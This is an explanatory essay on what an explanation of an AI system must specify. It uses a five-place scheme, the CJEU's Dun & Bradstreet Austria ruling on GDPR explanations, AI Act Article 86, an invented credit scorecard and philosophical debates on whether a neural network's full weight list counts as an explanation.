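# Explanandum, explanans and resolution: what an explanation of an AI system must specify

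## The five things an explanation has to specify

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The need is clearest with deep neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers that no engineer chose individually. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such systems, but they disagree on what an explanation is. In *GFGE*, a framework for comparing these methods, Zhong (2026) finds three rival positions on how explaining a system relates to interpreting it: some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explanation, others treat explanation as a precondition of interpretability, and others use the two words interchangeably.

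Some of the confusion probably comes from incomplete requests. "Explain this model" leaves open who does the explaining, who has to understand the result, which piece of behaviour is puzzling, what sort of thing would count as an answer, and how detailed the answer should be. A sentence with five blanks makes the gaps visible:

*S explains E to R by X at a given resolution.*

- S, the explainer, is the person or system that gives the explanation.
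- E, the explanandum, is whatever needs explaining: one output, a pattern of outputs, or a whole model.
- R, the recipient, is the person or system that the explanation is for. Many papers say "explainee".
- X, the explanans, is whatever does the explaining: a cause, a rule, a mechanism, a comparison case.
- Resolution is how finely X distinguishes the parts, states or cases of the system.

Resolution is the least familiar of these, and physics has the clearest model of it. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and a physicist who reports only temperature and pressure groups together all the arrangements that would give the same two readings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, calls this operation coarse-graining and stresses that the coarse description still describes the same system, only at a lower resolution.

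A description sorts the possible states of a system into bins and treats all the states in a bin alike. Description A has a higher resolution than description B if every bin of A fits inside some bin of B, and at least one bin of B contains several bins of A. Some pairs of descriptions can't be ranked this way. For example, grouping the cars in a car park by colour is usually neither finer nor coarser than grouping them by make. The question "in how much detail?" therefore has an exact answer only when merging the bins of one description produces the other, and a rough answer otherwise.

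### A detour off the freeway

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, use the example of a car's navigation system that plans the fastest route home. The route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next opportunity, taking the driver onto a slower road for no visible reason. The system planned this detour because it had received a report of an accident over the Traffic Message Channel, a radio service that sends coded traffic news to cars. The table fills in the five places for this case and then changes them one at a time. The message log and the driver who does not know the symbol come from Bohlender and Köhl; the other changes extend their example.

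| Place | In the example | Change only this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer (S) | the navigation system | a passenger who heard about the accident on the radio | The words can stay the same, but the passenger cannot see into the route planner and is guessing that the accident report is behind the detour. |
| Explanandum (E) | the route leaves the freeway and comes straight back | the expected arrival is later than usual | The same accident accounts for a different fact. |
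| Recipient (R) | an average driver | a driver who has never seen the accident symbol | The driver sees a mark on the map and is as puzzled as before. |
| Explanans (X) | an accident on the stretch that the route avoids | the planner's rule: take whichever route is fastest now | The driver learns a policy that holds on every trip, and nothing about today's road. |
| Resolution | one symbol at the place of the accident | the full log of traffic messages | The accident is in the log, but the average driver cannot find it there. |

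One can change each place separately, but changing one often forces a change in another. The log becomes usable again if the listener is an engineer, who reads such logs for a living and may need to know exactly which message triggered the detour. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the general rule that the speaker's causal model should sit at the level of description that matters to the listener's decisions. A symbol is enough for the driver, who has to decide whether to trust the detour.

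The explanandum also limits how coarse the explanans can be. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025), which deals with explanation in physics, starts from the claim that if a detailed model explains a phenomenon, then an abstraction of that model explains it too. The paper adds that if the abstraction goes too far, the phenomenon no longer follows from what is left. That point depends on the question. If the driver asks why the route leaves the freeway at all, "there is an accident ahead" is enough. If she asks why it rejoins at the next junction rather than the one after, the answer has to include the accident's location.

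### Where the places come from

The sentence combines five parts from very different periods, and nobody seems to have published all five together under these names.

The pair of explanandum and explanans comes from the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury column first drops and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube before it reaches the mercury, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room; then the mercury warms up as well, and it expands more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence that describes the phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. The explanans has two parts:

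- statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is in hot water);
- general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ (how mercury and glass expand, how badly glass conducts heat).

They then set four requirements. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws necessary for the derivation, be testable by experiment or observation, and consist of true sentences.

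In this account, the explanandum is a sentence, not the event itself, so two descriptions of one event are two explananda. If the sentence were only "the mercury ends up higher than it started", the explanans could omit the poor conductivity of glass, which explains the initial drop. The 1948 account therefore already made the detail of the answer depend on the detail of the question, though Hempel and Oppenheim do not put it that way.

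Hempel and Oppenheim's schema also leaves out the explainer and the recipient. An argument either meets the four requirements or fails them, whoever is listening. But they note that some everyday explanations omit parts of the explanans simply as "obvious", and that depends on the listener, since what is obvious to an adult may not be obvious to a child.

A why-question can also mean several things at once. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen addressed this in his pragmatic theory of explanation (1980), which *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes as a reaction to earlier accounts he found unsatisfactory. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the question as containing a contrast, asking why one thing is the case *rather than another*. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of why Adam ate the apple,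 which is a different question depending on which word is stressed. If the stress is on Adam, a good answer is that nobody else was around to eat it. If the stress is on the apple, a good answer, which can be true at the same time, is that the alternative was pie and Adam is on a diet.

Räz applies the point to machine learning. Answering "Why did this person get the prediction 0?" would in principle require the whole history of the model. "Why 0 rather than 1?" is narrower, because the answer only has to cover what separates the two predictions. A still narrower question is which inputs close to this person's would have produced a 1. The answer to that is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output.

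In the five-place sentence, the contrast belongs to E because it is part of what needs explaining, but it should stay optional. Räz points out that if a predictor is simple enough, such as a linear formula in a few variables, writing down the formula fully answers the open question. Contrasts can also draw attention away from what most needs scrutiny. A person who learns only how her own data would have to differ for a different result is taking the model as given, when the better question may be why anyone used that model.

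Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory, which makes explanation depend on the asker, puts too little restriction on what may count as an answer, so that even the kind of fact one cites becomes a matter of choice. Räz accepts the worry and limits how much an explanation can depend on the asker. An asker may choose to ask about nearby inputs that flip a prediction, but the answer then has to draw on facts about where the predictor switches from 0 to 1. In terms of the scheme, R can influence which E is to be explained and which resolution is useful, but not whether X is true.

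Work on AI came to treat the explainer and the recipient as standard parts of an explanation. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes explanation as an interaction between an explainer and an explainee, though one person may play both roles. Following the psychologist Denis Hilton, it distinguishes working out why an event happened from telling someone the result, when the explainer should leave out causes the listener already knows.

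*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) formalizes this in logic, with an explainer *i*, an explainee *j*, an explanans α and an explanandum β. It calls *i*'s picture of *j* adequate if, for every candidate α, *i* believes that α would explain β to *j* exactly when α really would. The paper proves that if an explainer has an adequate picture and knows which explanations *j* prefers, it will judge an explanation best for *j* exactly when it is best for *j*. The relation has places for these four things but not for the fifth, resolution, although *j*'s preferences could include a preference for coarse over fine explanations.

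Newer papers mostly rearrange the same parts. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reduces an explanation to explainer, explanandum and explainee. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses four parts: a self-explaining system, an addressee, a target, and an explanation that extends the addressee's beliefs until they justify the target. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reserves the word "explanation" for the process that leads from explanandum to explanans, so a heatmap that an algorithm produces over an image is the explanans.

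Resolution has the least precedent in the literature. The clearest statement of it is a remark in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), an introduction to methods for explaining deep networks. Samek and Müller suggest that ordinary users of an image classifier may be content with a coarse highlight over the region that mattered most, while developers who want to repair the classifier may need all the evidence "in the highest resolution", pixel by pixel, including evidence against the answer. This is a reasonable conjecture about what people need, but they do not report testing it. They also treat the level of detail as determined by who receives the explanation.

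### Two close relatives

Bohlender and Köhl's own characterization comes close to the five-place sentence. They say that a representation of some information explains an explanandum to a target group if working through it makes any representative member of the group understand the explanandum. A system is explainable to that group if some "means" can produce such a representation, and the means may be the system itself, another system or a human expert. (Their letters differ from the ones here, with X for the explanandum and E for the representation.) The means corresponds to the explainer, and the target group to the recipient. Their account splits the explanans into information and the form in which someone presents it.

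That split between information and form only partly captures resolution. Bohlender and Köhl use it to say that the same information can take a form that suits engineers or one that suits drivers. A road network shown as a map and the same network written as a list of connections would be a clear example. The message log and the symbol on the map are not, because many different logs would put the same symbol in the same spot. Replacing the log with the symbol changes the form and also discards information, and only the loss of information is a change of resolution. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and a purpose. This definition also leaves resolution partly unspecified, since one language can describe both a pixel and a whole region.

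The scheme in *Vers l'XAI sémantique* (Bollaert and Coppin, 2024) also has five elements, counting the explanans. The other four are the person who needs the explanation, with her motives for asking; the person or system that gives it, with its motives; the explanandum; and the context of the request. The "best explanation" is the explanans that suits all four. The scheme has context where the five-place sentence has resolution, but context is part of the situation in which somebody asks, while resolution is a property of the answer.

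In their running example, an AI system for maritime surveillance raises an alert about two boats, and an operator asks why it suspects people-smuggling. The grounds include the captain's past convictions, a tracking transponder that went silent outside the known fishing grounds, and an aerial photograph that may show the boats meeting at sea. The system could list all of this or just report that the boats' movements and the captain's record look suspicious. The operator, the alert and the context are the same either way, so the French scheme can rank one answer above the other but has no term for how they differ. The five-place sentence has such a term, but it can only record the operator's thirty-second deadline as a fact about R. Bohlender and Köhl ran into the same problem. They note that a complicated matter may be explainable with time to spare but not under time pressure, and they leave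 contexts to future work.

A separate place for resolution seems logically redundant, because X already has a resolution once it is written out in full. But the place is useful earlier, when someone asks for an explanation and X does not exist yet. The request "Show the driver the cause" allows both the log and the symbol, while adding "as a single point on the map" rules out the log and lets anyone check whether the system complied.

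### Resolution, scope, faithfulness and length

People who ask for "more detail" can mean several things. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) lists three of them as separate design criteria: granularity (small details or broad concepts), sparsity (how few features the explanation uses) and faithfulness (whether it matches what the model does). The request can also be about scope.

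Scope is how much behaviour the explanandum covers, from one output (a local explanation) to all of them (a global one). Samek and Müller describe an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses in a public collection of photographs, many of which carried a copyright tag. Researchers computed a heatmap for each horse picture, clustered the heatmaps, and found four strategies: detecting a horse with its rider, hurdles and other trappings of riding, a copyright tag in upright pictures, or a copyright tag in wide ones. If the two copyright strategies were merged, the account would still cover all the horse pictures, so its scope would be unchanged, but its resolution would be lower because it would no longer separate upright pictures from wide ones. A pixel-by-pixel heatmap of one photograph has a tiny scope and a very high resolution.

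A difference in explanandum is easy to confuse with a difference in resolution. Samek and Müller themselves, when discussing what different recipients need, move from patients who want a simple reason to hospitals and regulators who want patterns across many patients. The hospital has a different explanandum from the patient and is not asking for a less detailed version of the same explanation.

Faithfulness is how closely the explanans matches what the system actually does. Suppose the horse classifier labels a photograph correctly, and someone explains the label by the mane, the hooves and the shape of the ears. Those details may all be true of the photograph, and the explanation is fairly fine-grained, but it is unfaithful if the classifier was responding to the copyright tag. The explanation "It used something other than the animal" is much coarser but faithful. Hempel and Oppenheim's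 requirement that the sentences in an explanans be true rules out the unfaithful explanation, provided that the explanandum is about the classifier and not the horse.

In ordinary language, an explanation's length does not determine its resolution. In a well-known example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" and "because it was red" have the same number of words and are both true of the triangle, but "scarlet" is more specific. "Red" is the better explanation here, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. A longer answer can also be less precise, as "somewhere on the stretch between the next junction and the one after it" is than "at kilometre 41.3".

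Bohlender and Köhl mention in a footnote that information theory limits this freedom by setting a minimum size for an explanation that has to carry given information. Suppose an accident is equally likely to be anywhere on a hundred kilometres of freeway. Saying which half it is in takes one bit. Saying which of the thousand hundred-metre stretches it is in takes at least about ten bits on average, whatever abbreviations one uses.

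## A refused phone contract and what EU law says the applicant must be told

The law sometimes determines part of what an explanation must specify. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

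Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which specialises in such assessments, had produced the rating. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

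The information D&B gave CK did not fit the outcome. According to the Vienna court that later referred the case, the company had given her a score that showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B had also stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This statement explains neither result, although it is short and easy to understand. Equal weights can produce a high or a low score, depending on the input values. The statement therefore fails Hempel and Oppenheim's first requirement, because the refusal does not follow from it.

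A federal court ruled against D&B in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which had the job of enforcing it, then decided that D&B had already met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing new. CK challenged that decision in court. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine exactly what D&B must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who named four things as a minimum:

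- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The last item describes the resolution of the scoring rule. For example, if a rule gives the same points to everyone aged 26 to 40, those ages form one bin.

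### The Court's answer

The Vienna court asked, in essence, whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles that D&B had actually applied to her data. The Court of Justice kept most of that wording in its answer but dropped "exhaustive". D&B must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

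The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets a person express her point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and she can't do either properly if she doesn't understand the reasons. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the English and German words can refer to either the intelligibility or the value of the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is relevant but incomprehensible does not qualify.

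This is why the expert's list was a problem. The Court held that a company does not meet the requirement merely by providing a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. (A full list of a model's parameters would be even less so.) If the process is complicated, the company must still describe what it did in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used.

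The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The Court said that the national court could accept one, but it did not require every company to give one. As the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states, the national court decides the actual dispute.

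A counterfactual alone would probably not meet the duty to make clear which data the company used, because it mentions only the data it changes. For example, "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for longer" does not reveal that the company also looked at the applicant's age.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful to the calculation that was used, so a clear explanation of a different calculation is not enough. The Court held that if the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result, D&B must explain the procedure and principles behind the real profiling.

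### Trade secrets and the second recipient

Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see.

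The judgment therefore fills in the five places twice.

| Place | Explanation to the applicant | Disclosure when the company claims secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer (S) | D&B, which produced the score | D&B |
| Explanandum (E) | how D&B got from CK's personal data to her credit profile | the same, so that the recipient can decide how much of it CK may see |
| Recipient (R) | CK | the data protection authority or a court |
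| Explanans (X) | the procedure and principles actually applied, including which data D&B used; possibly how different data would have changed the result | the allegedly protected information itself |
| Resolution | fine enough for CK to understand and contest the decision, and coarser than a complex formula or a list of every step | as fine as the protected information is |

So the formula that the Court considered unsuitable as an explanation for CK may still have to be disclosed to a judge. The resolution differs because the two recipients have different roles.

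The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court could check that the company's account was true. The Court's answer on secrecy covers only the weighing of interests. Data protection authorities can check, because the GDPR gives them a general power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, but the judgment gives CK no comparable way to check. The expert had proposed one, a list of the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, but the Court did not adopt it.

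### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk AI system, according to the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The article applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except for one category. The law firm COBALT gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of an Annex III use.

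The right arises if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 fills two of the places differently from the GDPR right. The explainer is the organisation that took the decision. In a case like CK's, that could be the phone operator rather than the credit agency, depending on which of them counts as using the system. The explanandum is also wider. The GDPR right that the Court was interpreting attaches to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 86 has no such condition, so it also covers decisions made by an employee after reading a score, and the deployer has to say how much the score counted. The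 Act specifies the resolution only by the word "main". Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a future applicant in CK's position would still rely mostly on the GDPR.

On the wording of the amended Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that as the general date of application. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes those sections as the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of providers and other operators. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not cover it.

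The Article 86 right to an explanation may have little practical effect until the end of 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council have postponed the classification rule. Under a transitional rule in Article 111, the Act binds operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) If the Chapter III date is December 2027 for Annex III systems, as seems likely, every credit model now in use predates it, and a private deployer that never significantly redesigns its model may never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. This is an inference from the text, and a court could read it differently.

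### One scorecard, four recipients

D&B's formula is not public, so this section uses an invented scorecard instead. It adds up points for three factors and accepts anyone with 40 or more.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 25: 10; 26 to 40: 20; 41 or over: 30 |
| Time at current address | under 2 years: 5; 2 to 5 years: 15; over 5 years: 25 |
| District | A: 30; B: 15; C: 5 |

A 24-year-old who has lived in district B for one year gets 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 points, and the company refuses her. The company could tell her in a letter that it used her age, her district and her time at the address, and that it would have accepted her if she had lived there for two years. She would then know what to check and what would have changed the decision, even if she never saw the points.

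With a model this small, the company could also send her the scorecard. The Court held that sending a *complex* formula is not enough on its own, but this one takes a minute to work through. Räz accepts the whole formula as an answer for simple predictors like this. The four items on the expert's list would have amounted to something like this table, and whether they would have helped CK depends on how complicated D&B's real formula is.

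Now suppose the model stays the same and somebody else asks about it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. Creators build it, operators interact with it directly, executors take decisions on the basis of its output, decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training it, and examiners audit or investigate it. In the Austrian case, D&B is the creator, the phone company is the executor, CK is the decision-subject, and the authority or court is an examiner. (The GDPR uses "data subject" more broadly, and CK is one in the legal sense.)

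A regulator needs more detail than the applicant even if both ask the same question, because checking that the letter is true requires seeing the points, the intervals and the threshold. A regulator will usually also ask about the pattern across all applicants. The scorecard distinguishes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 kinds of applicant and refuses four of them, three in district C and one in district B. It never refuses anyone in district A, whatever their age and however recently they moved. An authority concerned with discrimination would want to know this first, but no letter to a single applicant would have to mention it.

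A developer, who is one of the creators, wants to know whether the scorecard's two-year line separates people who pay their bills from people who don't. The explanandum has changed with the recipient, and even a very detailed description of the scorecard wouldn't answer the developer's question, because the answer is in payment records.

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) discusses a developer and a regulator who read the same plot differently. Suppose a bar chart of the scorecard shows the difference in points between the best and worst value of each factor, with 25 for district and 20 each for age and time at the address. A developer may see that the model does not rely too heavily on any one factor. A regulator may see that the longest bar belongs to district, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin or income. Both readings are correct. Nobody in district A ever fails, which would matter most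 to the regulator, but the chart does not show this because it depends on the threshold as well as the points.

The general public has no role of its own in Tomsett and colleagues' list. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that it should receive explanations too. He says that people who use computational systems to govern others must be able to show the whole political community, not only the individuals a decision affects, that they exercise their power legitimately and with proper authority. If only CK learns why she was refused, other citizens still can't judge whether anyone should be scoring people this way.

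For the public, the explanandum should be how the company's rule treats all applicants rather than the 24-year-old's case, which could not be published without invading her privacy. The explanation might be that the rule refuses no one in district A, one in nine kinds of applicant in district B, and one in three kinds in district C. This is coarser than the scorecard because it leaves out age and time at the address, but it covers every applicant. Neither the GDPR right nor Article 86 would produce it, because only the person affected can use them. Lazar's argument therefore requires more than these two provisions do, if deciding who can get a phone contract counts as governing. That seems doubtful for one credit agency and one phone operator, but much more plausible if most landlords, banks and phone companies in a country rely on the same score.

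### Choosing what to leave out

If explanations should differ between audiences, the explainer decides what each audience hears and may use that freedom to hide things. The refused applicant's letter shows how easy this is. Any one of three changes would have got her the contract: two years at her address, being 26, or living in district A. The letter could truthfully give any of them in about the same length and detail. The company will probably choose the first, which it can defend as the most helpful because she only has to wait a year. It is also the least likely to make her think about discrimination.

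Neither a rule that explanations must be true nor a rule about resolution would prohibit this. The judgment offers some protection because the company has to make clear which data it used. She will at least learn that her district was an input, and she can then ask whether a different district would have changed the result. A recipient who can ask follow-up questions is harder to steer. The Court of Justice also spoke of variation in "the personal data taken into account", which could be read as covering every input. On that reading the company owes her all three changes, while on a weaker reading any one of them is enough. The Court left the Vienna court to choose between these readings.

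Giving every audience the same document would not solve the problem either. Even if a company sent everyone its complete formula, most applicants would be no better able to contest a refusal.

A more promising remedy is to require that every version follow from a single full record, and to give someone independent access to that record. A regulator with the scorecard can check that the letter to the applicant and the public summary are both consistent with it. This would expose a mismatch like the one in CK's case, where the score conflicted with the refusal. The company could still pick the convenient counterfactual unless the regulator also looks for what the letter omits.

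The second recipient in the judgment, the authority or court, is only a partial safeguard here, because the company's duty to go to it arises when the company claims that information is protected. A company that sends a true but selective letter makes no such claim, so the objection stands. The applicant's best protection is then the stronger reading, on which the company must tell her about every single change that would have reversed the decision.

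That is easy with three factors, because there are only six single changes to check. With twenty factors of three levels each, there are 40 single changes and another 760 ways to change two factors at once. The two-factor changes matter because, on a longer scorecard, an applicant can fall so far below the threshold that no single change would have reversed the refusal. That never happens with the three factors here, since living in district A is always enough. A letter that covered all these combinations would probably fail the Court's test of concision, as the formula did.

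## Listing every weight of an image classifier: does complexity defeat explanation?

A letter listing all 800 ways of changing one or two factors on a twenty-factor scorecard would be nearly useless to an applicant, but it might still be an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being one. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and use it to challenge a common belief in machine learning that more accurate systems are harder to explain. If people can only trust what they can explain, that belief implies that accuracy makes a system harder to trust. They find this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

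They respond by separating explanation from understanding. Complexity can prevent someone from understanding an explanation, since understanding depends partly on the person. But whether something is an explanation depends on how the explanans connects to the explanandum, and they argue that added complexity does not break this connection.

### One law or many

Erasmus and colleagues check the thesis against four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. The clearest case is Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive account, in which a law L and particular conditions C together entail the explanandum E. For example, the movement of a steel bearing on a flat table follows from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the condition that someone has brought a magnet close.

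Now replace the one law with several that jointly entail it:

- L₁, …, Lₙ entail L;
- L and C entail E;
- so L₁, …, Lₙ and C entail E.

A physicist could use the laws of motion and the laws that govern the force on the metal bearing, and add the starting distance and the table's friction to the conditions. Most people would find this explanation harder to understand, but the bearing's movement would still follow from laws and conditions.

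The thesis allows that some changes can defeat an explanation. Philosophers discuss the example of "hexed salt", which is salt that somebody has put a spell on. Mentioning the spell when explaining why the salt dissolved adds an irrelevant premise, which makes the explanation worse but does not defeat it. Claiming that *only* hexed salt dissolves does defeat it, because that law is false and so explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues add that the complexity of an accurate neural network is not irrelevant in the way the spell is.

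The argument for the other accounts is similar. In a statistical explanation, an extra fact may lower the probability that the explanans gives to the outcome, which makes the explanation less successful without changing its kind. A mechanistic explanation that lists more parts also still describes a mechanism.

This argument assumes that an explanation already exists. It shows that adding true and relevant detail to an explanation doesn't destroy it, but it doesn't show that every complicated thing has an explanation. For neural networks, a lot therefore depends on whether anyone can produce the first explanation.

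### From mammograms to handwritten digits

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It puts a mammogram into one of four categories, and it matched the experts' category 77% of the time in testing and 90% in later clinical use. The system uses ResNet-18, an image-processing network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights, the learned numbers that control how strongly one unit affects another.

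Their deductive explanation of a single classification lists every weight, the layout of the network and the numbers that encode the image. It adds the rule that the system assigns an image to the most probable class, and the category follows. (They also put the output value in the explanans. That looks like a slip, because the conclusion would then follow without the weights. The explanation works just as well if one leaves it out.)

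A much smaller network shows what such a list involves. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It has 30 hidden units between the pixels and the outputs, and 10 outputs, one per digit. Each unit also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its sum. The parameters are:

- 784 × 30 = 23,520 weights from the pixels to the hidden units;
- 30 biases for the hidden units;
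- 30 × 10 = 300 weights from the hidden units to the outputs;
- 10 biases for the outputs.

That makes 23,860. If pᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, hidden unit j has the value

hⱼ = f(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ pᵢ),

where f is a fixed curve that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Output k has the value

oₖ = f(dₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼ hⱼ),

and the network's answer is the digit with the largest output.

Someone with the 23,860 parameters and the 784 pixel values of one picture can derive the answer "7" by hand. The 23,820 multiplications take about 66 hours at ten seconds each. She will then know that these numbers had to produce a 7, but she probably still won't be able to say whether the horizontal bar at the top of the digit affected the answer.

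### Valid, but is it good?

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "straightforward" for an explanation at this level, which gives the calculation as the network carries it out. They work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, and they separate whether an explanation is valid from how good it is. Validity requires, among other things, an unbroken causal chain and testable predictions. How good an explanation is depends on virtues such as simplicity, success with new data, and accounting for many observations together.

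Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the straightforward explanation to a brute-force proof. Running a network's whole calculation for every picture in a set gives a tight guarantee of its accuracy on that set, but takes a lot of computation. For the digit network and 10,000 pictures, that means about 238 million multiplications, which is easy for a computer. Checking every possible picture with 256 shades of grey per pixel is infeasible, because the number of such pictures has 1,889 digits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also report a finding by Gross and colleagues (2024) that faithful accounts of a network's mechanism allow shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. Unlike the full trace, a good explanation therefore reduces the work needed.

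By these standards the full trace seems valid but not good. It refers to real parts of the network, it has no gaps, and a single wrong number could show that it is false. But each picture needs a new trace, so another picture of a 7 takes another 66 hours, and the first trace is almost no help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the useful signal, and that the right precision depends on what the person wants to use the explanation for.

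Erasmus and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since they also say that an explanation can be bad. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity differently, though, valuing it as a sign that an explanation is likely to be true. Evidence of truth can't be what the full trace lacks, because anyone who has copied the weights correctly already knows that the trace is true.

### Is a list of weights a law?

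In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies to Erasmus and colleagues that their claim that opaque systems such as neural networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, whether or not anyone knows them, because every output has causes. It is false if "explanation" means a true description that somebody can give. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean descriptions, so they have to answer the charge that their claim is false.

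One of Páez's reasons is that a trained network contains no laws. Hempel insisted in 1965 that a law must be general, and that a summary of finitely many particular facts is not a law. "The weight from pixel 312 to hidden unit 4 is −0.27" is a particular fact, and the full list for the digit network is 23,860 such facts joined by "and". Páez also considers laws that connect classes of inputs to outputs, but rejects them because no class of inputs leads to the correct decision every time.

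He is right about the list, but the derivation doesn't need the weights to be laws. In Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer example, the glass tube and the mercury are among the particular conditions, and the laws describe how any glass and any mercury behave. The weights can be conditions too. The general statement is then that any network with this layout, whatever its weights, uses the two formulas above to turn any picture into an answer.

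That statement is general enough, but it is mathematical and true by the definition of such a network, whereas Hempel had laws of nature in mind. The objection therefore counts against Erasmus and colleagues' claim that the deductive account applies to networks just as it does to any other scientific phenomenon. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that the output follows from true statements about the network.

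Páez makes a similar complaint about causal accounts of explanation. He thinks talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the signals that pass between units are numbers, not physical quantities. Whether he is right depends on what a cause is. If A causes B when changing A would change B, which is roughly James Woodward's theory, then anyone with the weights can find out what a hidden unit causes by setting it to zero. Páez himself says a counterfactual theory would have been a more natural choice for networks.

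### Explaining the whole model

According to Páez, all four accounts were meant for particular facts or events, such as the classification of one picture. People often want an explanation of the whole model, and he thinks a whole model is more like a law than an event. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws.

This objection does not affect explanations of single outputs, but it seriously limits the claim that networks are explainable. Suppose the digit network mistakes 4s for 9s far more often than it makes any other error. An engineer with a full trace of 200 such mistakes could derive each one and still not know why the network makes this error so often.

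Erasmus and colleagues propose to explain one general fact about the mammogram system, its high accuracy, by treating details of the training process as statistical laws and the nature of the training data as the conditions. Páez objects that they never show how such details could be laws, and this seems fair. The fact that the researchers trained the system on 41,479 mammograms does not by itself give any probability that its output is right.

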